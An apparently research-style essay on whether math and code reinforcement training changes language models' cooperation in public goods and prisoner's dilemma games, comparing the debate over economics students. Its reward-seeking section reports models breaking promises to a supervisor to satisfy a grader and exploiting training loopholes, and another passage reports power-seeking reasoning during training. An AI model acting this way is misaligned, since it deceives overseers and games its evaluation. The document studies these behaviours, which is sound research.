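# Does training on formal problem solving change how language models behave in social dilemmas?

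## Social dilemmas, formal training, and the suspected link between them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. A standard example is a shared fishing ground, where each crew profits from an extra haul but the stock collapses if every crew takes one. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas with small games played for points or money. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives the rules as text and replies with a choice. Researchers then calculate its cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which it gives up some of its own payoff to help the group.

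Developers now train language models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Much of this training goes into reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. Some studies, including *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), find that reasoning models cooperate less than others. It is harder to tell whether the training on mathematics and code caused this gap, because a reasoning model usually differs in several other ways from the models it is compared with.

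### A public goods game in full

In a public goods game, players keep money or put it in a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among everyone, contributors or not. In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each. Each either contributes all 100 or keeps them, without knowing what the others will do. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among the four.

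If all four players contribute their 100 points, the pool of 400 doubles to 800 and each player ends with 200. If one player keeps the 100 points instead, the pool of 300 doubles to 600 and each player receives 150. The three contributors end with 150, while the free-rider ends with 250, including the 100 points kept. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 100.

The same arithmetic covers every case a player can face:

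| Other players who contribute | Result of contributing | Result of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping is better by 50 points in every row. A contribution of 100 becomes 200 in the pool, and only a quarter of that, 50 points, comes back to the contributor. The other players' choices change both columns by the same amount, so keeping earns more whatever a player expects the others to do. "Everyone keeps" is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It also leaves each player with half of what it would have earned if everyone had contributed.

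*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of cooperation at different stages of model training, gives the general rule. With n players and a multiplier r, the return per contributed unit is α = r/n, which each player receives for every unit in the pool, whoever put it there. A contributor loses 1 − α on each unit, and the group as a whole gains r − 1. The game is a dilemma as long as r is above one and α is below one. In the example, α is 0.5. Liu and colleagues vary it from 0.4 to 0.8, which changes a contributor's loss per unit from 0.6 to 0.2, so they can see how a model's choices respond to the size of the loss.

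"Best private choice" here means best for a player who counts only its own points. Each contribution leaves the player who makes it 50 points worse off and gives each of the other three players 50, or 150 in all, so a player who values another's point at more than a third of its own has good reason to contribute and is not miscalculating. According to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people contribute on average 37.7% of what they hold in public goods games and cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

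When the same group plays repeatedly, a player who free-rides in one round may lose the others' contributions in later rounds, so free-riding is no longer always the best choice. Liu and colleagues study this with self-play, in which copies of one model play against each other. Their games run for 200 rounds, and the instructions give a 99% chance of another round after each one.

### The other games

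The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem with two players. In Li and Shirado's version, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. Each player ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, that player ends with nothing and the other with 300.

In the dictator game, one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to another player, who has none. The second player makes no decisions, so the game isolates generosity from any guess about what a partner will do. It is not strictly a social dilemma, because giving creates no new points.

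In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player who cares only about its own points should accept any positive offer, so the smallest offer a player will accept measures how many points it will give up to punish a low offer.

In games with costly punishment, that personal sacrifice is explicit. In one game, a player who gave 50 points to a partner and got nothing back can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In another, the punisher is an onlooker who has seen one participant gain 30 points by making another lose 50. The punisher gets no points in return in either game. Researchers count such punishment as helping the group because it can deter free-riding.

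In two other games from the set that Liu and colleagues use, self-interest does not always favour holding back. In one of them, the volunteer's dilemma, a single volunteer is enough to provide a benefit to everyone. With three players, a benefit of 4 points each and a 1.5-point deduction for volunteering, a lone volunteer nets 2.5 points and the others get 4. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets zero. A player does best to volunteer only if nobody else does, since a second volunteer loses 1.5 points without adding to the benefit. Exactly one player therefore volunteers in every equilibrium where players don't randomise.

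In the assurance game, a player can take a safe 3 points by staying out of a joint project. In one three-player version, each player who joins gets 3.6 points if at least two join, and nothing otherwise. Everyone joining and everyone staying out are both Nash equilibria. A purely self-interested player will join if it expects the others to, so low cooperation suggests caution or distrust. This makes the game a useful companion to the public goods game, where a player may keep its points out of distrust, self-interest or both.

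### How developers train a language model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually complete example of language model training. The Allen Institute for AI released this family of models together with the training data and copies saved during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, using up to 5.9 trillion word fragments from web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. It then trains for a shorter period on material with more mathematics and code. The result is the base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant.

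Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model to imitate example answers, which for a reasoning model include long worked solutions. Preference training follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these judgements and reinforce the answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, instead adjusts the model on the pairs directly. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point, and the checkpoints that descend from one base model form a lineage.

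*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) introduced the name RLVR. It kept the RLHF training method but replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The reward is 10 if the answer is correct and zero if it is not. Part of the training used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with known answers. An invented problem of this kind might ask how many rolls are left after a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. The model writes out its working, and the program picks out the final number and gives the model 10 if it is 34. The reward depends only on that number, so muddled reasoning that reaches 34 still receives the full 10.

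For harder mathematics, the comparison has to accept equivalent forms of the same answer, such as one half and 0.5. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a program extracts the final answer from a marked box and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests and gives a reward only if all of them pass. Other developers give partial credit for the fraction of tests passed.

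Training then uses the reward to change the model. In the method behind Olmo 3, the model answers the same problem several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the correct attempts, which score 0.75 above it, more likely in future and the wrong ones, which score 0.25 below it, less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model can't learn from the comparison, so Ettinger and colleagues discard the group.

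This procedure involves no other person whose points might rise or fall, and the checker gives the same reward whether the model would share a pool or take it all for itself. Any effect on cooperation is therefore a side effect, but training can change behaviour it doesn't target. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only to follow precise instructions, better scores on that skill came with worse scores on general chat. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores across their tests tended to fall as training moved a model further from its starting point, and they include a penalty that limits this movement. Olmo 3's developers left that penalty out, which permits larger changes.

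Real pipelines depart from the standard order. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a coding model from the software company JetBrains that goes straight from SFT to RLVR. They saw no need for a reward model that might add noise, because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several models through their training stages, lists the reinforcement stage of Apertus 1.5 before its preference training. It also includes Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a variant that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. The checkpoint after reinforcement learning can therefore follow different training stages in different lineages.

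The last stage also includes material other than mathematics and code. Those two subjects make up about half of the roughly 105,000 prompts used in reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning model. Most of the rest are instruction-following prompts, and about a fifth of the total are general chat, which a second language model grades for quality. Kojic and colleagues report a similar share of mathematics and code for Mellum 2, at 45% for the version that answers directly and 50% for the version that reasons first. The remainder includes tool use, puzzles and factual questions. Models also train on formal material long before reinforcement learning begins. By the final phase of Mellum 2's pretraining, code is 59% of the text and mathematics is 18%.

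### The question, stated exactly

To isolate the effect of formal training, we can compare two copies of the same model that differ only in that one has had additional RLVR training on mathematics and code. The treatment effect is that copy's cooperation rate in social dilemmas minus the other copy's. The suspected effect is negative, meaning that formal training would make the model cooperate less.

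The most important condition is that everything else stays the same. This includes the pretraining, the example answers, the preference judgements and the framing, which is the name, story and wording given to a game without changing its payoffs. It also includes how much each copy may write before it chooses, because a reasoning model works at length before it answers, and that deliberation might alter its choice even if the training on mathematics had not changed its inclinations.

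The label "reasoning model" is a poor proxy for formal training. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning, and an Instruct version, which answers directly, and both go through RLVR with mathematics and code. The Instruct version's reinforcement learning mix contains more prompts, about 172,000 against 105,000. Comparing the two could help show the effect of reasoning at length, but not the effect of formal training, because both had it. The RL-Zero variants come closer to isolating formal training, since the Allen Institute trained one on mathematics alone and another on code alone, from the same base model.

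Comparisons across companies are even harder to interpret. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports a 48-fold spread in cooperation between models, and the company behind a model explains more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning capability. If a reasoning model from one company cooperates less than a non-reasoning model from another, any difference between the companies' long and mostly secret training processes could be the cause. Comparing two released models therefore cannot separate the effect of formal training (a treatment effect) from differences that existed before it (a selection effect).

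### Why economics students are a useful comparison

Economists have debated a similar question since 1981. Economics students often cooperate less than other people in social dilemmas, which may be because the teaching makes them less cooperative, because less cooperative people choose to study economics, or because the experiments measure something other than willingness to cooperate. Similar explanations could apply to models: the formal training may lower cooperation, the models that received it may have differed beforehand, or a model may treat the game as an exam question with a right answer. The research designs are also similar. Comparing economics students with other students resembles comparing released models, following students through a degree resembles following one model lineage through its checkpoints, and randomly assigning people to different lessons resembles training copies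 of one model in different ways. Decades of debate have exposed weaknesses in each design when it is used with people, and most of these also affect studies of models.

Models differ from students in two ways. First, developers choose a model's training, whereas students choose their own course, so uncooperative models cannot have selected mathematics for themselves. The groups can still differ for reasons unrelated to the extra training, because developers decide which checkpoint gets this expensive stage and often change the data or the preference training at the same time. Second, a developer can copy a checkpoint exactly and train only one of the copies, which a university cannot do with students.

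Economics courses also differ in content from formal training. They teach self-interest as an assumption, which algebra and sorting algorithms do not contain, and may work through the free-rider problem with keeping the money as the answer. If economics courses do make people less cooperative, the cause may be what they teach about how others behave, and that effect would not carry over to a model rewarded for correct sums. A language model's pretraining text may well include the economists' argument. Li and Shirado withheld the number of rounds from their models partly because the models might have learned about research on repeated games. In the two-copy comparison, both copies would have learned this material, but only one would have extra practice in working problems through to a checkable answer.

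## Theory: how training on mathematics and code could change a model's play

If training on mathematics and code lowers a model's cooperation rate, the cause must be some skill or habit that the training rewards and that also affects how the model plays. Candidates range from better arithmetic to a tendency to maximize anything that looks like a score, and most of them could produce the same drop in contributions to a public goods game. To tell them apart, we need a more precise account of how habits learned in training carry over to other tasks and why players contribute.

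### How training spreads habits it does not reward

Reinforcement makes whole answers more or less likely, along with everything in them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be a score for some trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. For any trait that a reader can score from the text alone, the change in its average level is

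ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. Suppose half of a model's answers have the trait, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the other answers by 0.9. The trait's share rises from 50% to 55%, and the covariance is 0.05. The trait need not have helped to earn the reward, as long as it tended to appear in the answers that did.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this on an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They made a trait correlate with answer quality but did not reward the trait itself. It became more common when it was associated with good answers and less common when it was associated with bad ones. If no answer displayed the trait, its frequency could not change. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer from the user, and rewarded it only for being correct.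 Over 100 training steps, the equation closely tracked changes in how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model's answers.

For a public goods game, the equation implies that cooperation falls when training makes "keep" more probable relative to "contribute". It doesn't explain why practice on algebra would do this, but it narrows the possible explanations, because reinforcement on algebra can only select habits that appear in answers to algebra problems, such as checking sums, ignoring the story or writing at length. Contributing to a pool never appears in those answers, so it can change only as a by-product of selecting a habit that does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures how much different training pressures contribute to a trait's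 spread.

### A simple model of choice

Suppose a player values its own points at 1 each and other players' points at a each. It contributes when a times the gain to others exceeds its own net cost. In the four-player game, where a unit costs the player 0.5 and gives the others 1.5, this yields the threshold of 1/3 from the earlier example. With n players and a return of α per contributed unit, the general condition is

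a > (1 − α) / ((n − 1)α).

With four players, the threshold is 1/2 when α is 0.4 and 1/12 when α is 0.8. A player with an a of 0.2 will therefore keep its points when α is 0.5 and contribute them when α is 0.8. Researchers can vary α and estimate a player's concern for others from the value at which it starts contributing.

This only works if the player understands the payoffs. A model that fails to divide the pool by four calculates that contributing 100 points brings 200 back to itself, so it contributes even if a is zero. If a is zero and the model learns to do the sum correctly, it will keep its points, and its cooperation rate will fall although its concern for others has not changed. Leaving out the doubling has the opposite effect. The model then calculates that each contributed unit costs it 0.75 and gives the others 0.75 in total, so it contributes only if a is above 1. With an a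 of 0.5, it keeps its points but would contribute if it calculated the payoffs correctly.

Training can also change a player's cooperation rate without changing a, by making its choices more consistent. A player whose a is 0.2 should always keep its points in the standard game, but if it chooses almost at random, it will contribute about half the time. Training that makes its choices more consistent will lower that rate towards zero. The same training would raise the rate of a player whose a is 0.5.

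In the dictator game, the giver loses one point for each point given, so the model of choice predicts no gift unless a, the weight on the other player's points, exceeds 1. A player that gives away half is probably following a rule about fair shares, which a single weight cannot represent.

### What a player expects of its partners

In a public goods game played once, a player whose weight a is fixed has no reason to think about what its partners will do. Expectations matter if a player's concern for others depends on how they behave. Suppose a player gives a weight of 0.5 to partners who contribute and 0.1 to partners who don't. If it thinks each partner will contribute with probability p, its average weight is 0.1 + 0.4p, which exceeds 1/3, the threshold for contributing, when p is above 58%. Training that lowered its estimate of p from 65% to 50% would stop it contributing, even if its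 arithmetic and its attitude to cooperative partners did not change.

Better calculation can lower a selfish player's contributions in a single game but raise them in a long one, because repeated play gives the player a reason to care what its partners will do. With a 99% chance of another round, as in the instructions that Liu and colleagues gave their models, a game lasts 100 rounds on average. Suppose the player's three partners contribute 100 points each for as long as everybody does, and stop for good once anyone keeps their points. Contributing throughout earns the player 200 points a round, or 20,000 in total. Keeping from the start earns 250 points once and 100 in each later round, or 10,150 in total. If the partners turn out to be free-riders who always keep, the player loses only 50 points by contributing once to test them. A selfish player should therefore make that trial if it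 sees even about a one in 200 chance that its partners are cooperative.

Even when the assurance game is played only once, a player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. In the three-player version, the safe option earns 3 points and a successful project earns 3.6, so a selfish player gains by joining only if they are more than 83% sure that at least one partner will join too. If the partners decide independently and are equally likely to join, each must be at least 59% likely to do so.

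### Better comprehension

The simplest of the possible mechanisms is that training makes the model better at arithmetic. Training rewards correct answers, so the model gets better at finding the quantities in a text and combining them, and this improvement carries over to the rules of a game. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that skills carry over in this way. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model, by reinforcement on mathematics problems alone. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13.0% to 55.7%. It also improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding benchmark and from 42.6% to 57.7% on a set of hard science questions, although the training included neither subject.

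A model that improved this much very likely also got better at working out each player's payoff in a four-player game. The effect on its cooperation rate depends on which mistakes it made before. It would contribute less if it had overestimated its own return from contributing, and more if it had underestimated the group's gain. Either way, the effect should largely disappear when researchers print the full payoff table in the prompt, because the untrained copy then no longer has to calculate the payoffs.

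### Treating the game as an exercise

A model trained on math word problems can earn its reward by ignoring the story and doing the calculation. A social dilemma has much the same form, a short story with some numbers and a request for one answer. If the model treats it as another exercise, it will look for the correct answer, and the textbook solution to a public goods game is the Nash equilibrium, in which no one contributes.

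In the model of choice, this habit sets a to zero during the game. It does not necessarily affect how the same language model advises a user on splitting a bill with friends. It should also do little harm in the assurance game, where everyone joining is the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this type of reasoning in models' explanations of their choices. Seven copies of a model played each public goods game for 15 rounds, and players could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The prompts gave the rules and the history of play but no goal. Where cooperation failed, the models tended to explain their choices in terms of maximising their own payoff.

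If the prompt doesn't state a goal, a model has to assume one, and maximising its own points is an obvious guess for a model that has solved thousands of optimisation problems. It would explain its choices the same way if it had instead become less concerned for others. Stating the goal in the prompt can help distinguish these two possibilities. If the instruction is to maximise the group's total, the correct solution is to contribute everything, so a model that was merely solving the exercise should start doing so at once.

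### Erosion of habits from preference training

Preference training favours answers that people like, and people may well like an assistant that shares. If so, some of a language model's cooperation is a learned tendency stored in the same parameters that mathematical training later adjusts. Mathematical training doesn't reward this tendency, so updates that improve the model's algebra may gradually weaken it. This would lower *a* in the model of choice. The language model should then also become less generous in the dictator game, where it has no partner's move to predict and almost nothing to calculate.

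How much a model forgets depends heavily on the kind of training. Huan and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to train a second copy of their base model, this time by SFT on worked solutions from a larger model. On a test of following instructions, the base model scored 69.2%, the SFT copy 42.3% and the reinforcement copy 70.0%. On questions about a conversation, the SFT copy fell from 10.0% to 1.7% while the reinforcement copy rose to 28.2%. Reinforcement mostly made connectives such as "but" and "so" more likely, while SFT raised the likelihood of many words with no bearing on the problem. The base model had never had preference training, however, so the experiment can't show what happens to habits learned that way.

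The order of the training stages also limits where erosion can occur. In Olmo 3's Think model, only RLVR could cause it, because SFT comes before the model learns the habits that could be eroded. Erosion by reinforcement could not explain low cooperation in Apertus 1.5, where preference training comes last, or in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which has no preference training. Erosion is most plausible where a developer trains a finished assistant to imitate long mathematical solutions.

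### Reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on many tasks that differ in content but are all graded. Working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In a game with points, a reward-seeking model might treat its own points as the grade and try to maximise them.

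Højmark and colleagues measured this tendency by changing what models believed about their grader. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%.

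This is good evidence that reinforcement can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the effect may not appear in every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. One possible reason is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical study of a toy model, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when the tasks are more diverse, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's framework leads to a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing power. If every task is an equation, a model gets as much reward from a habit of solving equations as from a habit of studying the grader, but only studying the grader still helps when the tasks change. Training on mathematics alone should therefore produce less reward-seeking than the broad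 mixtures that developers now use. Flawed graders can also lead to reward-seeking, because models often learn to exploit loopholes in their training tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports this in four artificial environments.

The weakest step in this mechanism is the last one, from seeking a high grade to seeking points in the game. The points belong to a fictional player, so a model that is looking for its real grader may ignore them and focus on the researchers. If it concludes that they are testing its character, it will contribute. Højmark and colleagues found models that reasoned in this way, including one that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Reward-seeking could therefore increase or decrease cooperation, depending on what the model thinks the test is for.

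### More deliberation before each answer

Writing out long reasoning helps with hard mathematics, so training that rewards correct answers can teach a model to write more before answering. The habit may persist when the model plays a game. An untrained copy that replies in one line may give the response that sounds cooperative, while the trained copy writes out the payoffs, works out that keeping its money earns more whatever the other players do, and acts on that result. If researchers asked the untrained copy for a page of reasoning, it might reach the same conclusion. The amount of writing would then explain the difference in play, which should disappear when both copies write equally long answers.

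Longer reasoning does not always lead a model to keep more for itself, though. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, and average contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 out of 20 tokens. At the low setting, 7% of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer and none were 15 or more. At the high setting, 30% were 5 or fewer and 66% were 15 or more. Longer reasoning therefore seems to have pushed this model towards both extremes. Players could punish one another, which gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute, so the result might differ in a single round without punishment.

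### The case for no effect

Reinforcement learning on mathematics may leave a model's play unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a small assistant model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, some with reinforcement learning and others with SFT. They tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks for common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Scores on these benchmarks barely changed as reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics, whereas with SFT even small gains in mathematics came with sharp drops in those scores.

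Shenfeld and colleagues could predict the losses from how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If a model originally splits its choices evenly between two answers, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90–10 gives 0.51. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models.

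Reinforcement tends to keep the model close to the original because the model learns from its own answers. In the image experiment, the network had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit was a correct label for an even picture. A network that already tends to answer "4" when it sees a 4 is rewarded and has no need to change. SFT may train the same network to answer "2", which is equally correct but forces it to change. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the lack of one in Olmo 3's training is not in itself a reason to expect large side effects. They also found that SFT on answers from a reinforcement-trained model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement itself, which suggests that the content of the answers matters more than the training method.

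Even so, these results leave room for an effect on cooperation. The benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and a model could keep all its abilities while becoming less willing to share. A small average shift can also hide a large change in one behaviour. In the four-player game, a player whose *a* drops from 0.35 to 0.32 goes from always contributing to never contributing, because *a* has fallen below the threshold of 1/3. A model's behaviour at the end of training is also not a reliable guide to its behaviour earlier in training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found power-seeking reasoning in 25% of one Olmo 3 model's answers after SFT, 46% early in RLVR and 12% at the end of RLVR.

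Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour outside the training tasks when it rewards that behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and their models improved on most of the outside benchmarks they tried. Training on mathematics and code rewards neither sharing nor keeping, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that it has little or no effect on either.

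### What each mechanism predicts

The predictions below compare two copies of a model, one of which has had extra training on mathematics and code. The dilemma is a public goods game played once. In the comprehension questions, the model has to work out what each player would earn in a given case. The last column gives predictions for a prompt that tells the model whether to maximise its own points or the group's total.

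| Mechanism | Dilemma | Assurance game | Comprehension questions | Stated beliefs about partners | Prompt that says whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better comprehension | Up or down, depending on earlier mistakes | Choices fit the model's stated beliefs better | Higher scores | Little change | The model pursues either goal more accurately |
| Treating the game as an exercise | Down | Little change, or more joining | No change | More partners expected to keep | Full switch: contributes for the group's total, keeps for its own |
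| Erosion of habits | Down, if preference training had raised cooperation | Little change | No change | Little change | Cooperation returns for the group's total, if the model still follows instructions well |
| Reward-seeking | Down if its own points look like the grade, up if cooperation does | Joins if that promises a better grade | No change | Little change, but beliefs about the grader matter | Follows the prompt if it seems to reveal the grading |
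| More deliberation | Changes only if the trained copy writes more | Changes only if the trained copy writes more | Higher scores with more writing | May change with more writing | More accurate pursuit of either goal with more writing |
| No effect on play | No change | No change | Perhaps higher scores, without a change in play | No change | No change |

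## Economics students compared with other people

The dispute over economics students began with a side result. Gerald Marwell, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, and his graduate student Ruth Ames ran twelve public goods experiments to test the free-rider hypothesis, which holds that people contribute little or nothing to a good they can enjoy without paying for it. They recruited economics students only for the last experiment. Marwell chose the title of their paper as a challenge to economists, according to *Experimental approaches to public economics* (2005), an editorial in the journal that published the paper.

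### Games played for money

*Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) describes a basic experiment in which each participant had 225 tokens and supposedly belonged to a group of 80. A token kept earned one cent. A token put in the pool earned the group 2.2 cents on average, of which the contributor got back one eightieth. The return per contributed unit was therefore 0.0275, and by the formula given earlier, a player should contribute only if they value another member's money at more than about 0.45 of their own. The 32 high-school pupils put in 42% of their tokens. Most later variations, with different group sizes, payoffs and information, produced average contributions between 40% and 60%.

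The 32 economics students, all in their first semester of graduate school, contributed 20%. By coincidence, a panel made up mostly of economists had predicted roughly the same figure for ordinary participants.

The two groups differed in more than their subject. Marwell and Ames doubled the value of the economists' tokens, but the higher stakes probably don't explain much, because another group with doubled tokens gave 47%. Age is also a weak explanation, since college students gave 43% to 50% in the standard versions of the game. Sex is a more serious problem. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, point out that economics graduate classes were mostly male, while the comparison groups were half female. In their own experiment, men were 24 percentage points more likely to defect than women, other things equal. If that figure carried over to this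 game, an all-male class would give about 12 points less than a half-female one, which would account for around half of the 22-point gap.

It is also unclear how much economics these students had learned. Only two of the 32 could name the theory behind the experiment, though many had presumably taken economics as undergraduates. When Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution would be, more than a third of the students refused to answer or gave replies too complex to classify. The economics students were about half as likely as other participants to say that fairness had concerned them. Marwell and Ames suggested selection and teaching as possible explanations.

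In *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, Carter and Irons (1991) used an ultimatum game over $10 to try to separate these explanations. According to a longer version of *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, economics majors kept $6.15 on average as proposers, while other students kept $5.44. As responders, the 43 economics majors would accept as little as $1.70 on average, compared with $2.44 for the 49 other students. If teaching caused these differences, beginners should play like everybody else and only advanced students should differ. Carter and Irons concluded that "economists are born, not made" (quoted in Frey and Meier, 2003), meaning that economics students were already different when they started.

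The ultimatum game is an awkward measure of cooperation, however. A proposer may offer less out of greed or because they expect the other player to accept it. A responder who accepts $1.70 leaves the proposer with $8.30, while one who refuses leaves both with nothing, so the economics majors' willingness to accept less is self-interested but hardly uncooperative. Carter and Irons also gave the proposer's role to students who had scored higher in a word game. Frank and colleagues suggest that economics majors may have felt more entitled to a larger share after winning the word game because they learn that wages reflect productivity.

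Frank and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma instead. Li and Shirado later gave language models the same payoffs, with 100 points in place of each dollar. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Each payment included a random amount, so students couldn't work out what their partners had done. In some groups, students could make unenforceable promises to cooperate. The table converts the published defection rates into cooperation rates.

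| Version and students | Economics majors | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| All 534 choices | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Promises allowed | 71.4% | 74.1% |
| No promises | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| No promises, first and second year | 26.3% | 46.3% |
| No promises, third and fourth year | 30.0% | 59.8% |

The overall gap is almost 22 points. Among the 207 students who had treated both partners alike, Frank and colleagues found a gap of 17 points after adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the experiment. The standard error was 7.8 points, so the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 32 points.

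Letting players make promises nearly closed the gap between economics majors and other participants, although the promises did not change the payoffs. This result does not fit well with the idea that economics majors simply care less about other people's money. It fits better with a difference in what they expect from strangers, or in how they interpret a game when nobody has mentioned cooperating. There is some evidence for the second explanation. When asked for their reasons, 31% of economics students mentioned only features of the game, compared with 17% of the others. Mathematical training might similarly change a model's play by leading it to treat a dilemma as an exercise. Many participants came from courses that taught the prisoner's dilemma, but Frank and colleagues briefed everyone at length and checked that they understood the payoffs, so the groups probably did not differ in how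 well they understood the game.

In the last two rows, the gap between economics majors and other students grows from 20 points to about 30, almost entirely because the other students cooperate more in later years while economics majors barely change. If economics teaching contributes to the wider gap, it does so by holding back a change that other students go through. The rows also describe different people, and some of the more cooperative economics students may have switched subject before their third year. Frank and colleagues dealt with that problem in a separate survey that questioned the same students before and after a course.

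### Charity, lost letters and membership dues

Students may behave differently in a game than they do when they don't know that anyone is studying them. Three studies of behavior outside the laboratory have conflicting results.

Frank and colleagues sent a questionnaire about charitable giving to 1,245 professors in 23 disciplines and received 576 usable replies. Of the 75 economists, 9.3% reported giving nothing to charity. The figure was 1.1% in professional schools such as nursing and business, and between 2.9% and 4.2% in the other five groups of disciplines. After a rough adjustment for income, economists gave 91% of what their earnings would predict. They reported volunteering slightly more than average.

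The headline figure depends on only seven economists who gave nothing. If three of them had given a dollar, it would have fallen to 5.3%. One comparison group, the 48 mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers, is more relevant to language models because its members' training is closest to practice on problems with checkable answers. Two of them gave nothing, a share similar to those in the humanities and the natural sciences. The group is too small to reveal a modest effect, but these results show no sign that formal subjects in general are associated with free-riding.

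The survey also relied on what people said about themselves. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that economists might be more candid about giving little. They therefore left an unsealed, stamped and addressed envelope in the classroom shortly before each of 64 upper-level classes at George Washington University, 32 in economics and 32 in other subjects. Each envelope held ten $1 bills and a note saying that the money repaid a loan. Students returned 18 of the envelopes from economics classes (56%) and 10 of the others (31%).

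This result is the reverse of the pattern in the games, but the evidence is weak. Yezer and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Nobody knows who picked up each envelope, so the researchers could not adjust for sex or age, or check that the finder was an economics major. Some envelopes may have lain unnoticed until the next class came in, which would have made the two groups look more alike than they were. Yezer and colleagues also mention that advanced economics may attract more studious and better-behaved students, in which case the courses may not have made anyone more honest.

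Returning a letter also resembles a dictator game more than a social dilemma, and the money already belongs to somebody else. A student could respect other people's property and still choose not to contribute their own tokens to a shared pool.

The experiment is more convincing as a warning about surveys. When Yezer and colleagues asked students in introductory classes how likely they were to return a lost $100, the average answer was 68%, but only 44% of the real envelopes were returned. The survey and the experiment involved different students and different sums, but a gap that large makes it risky to treat self-reported generosity as a measure of behaviour.

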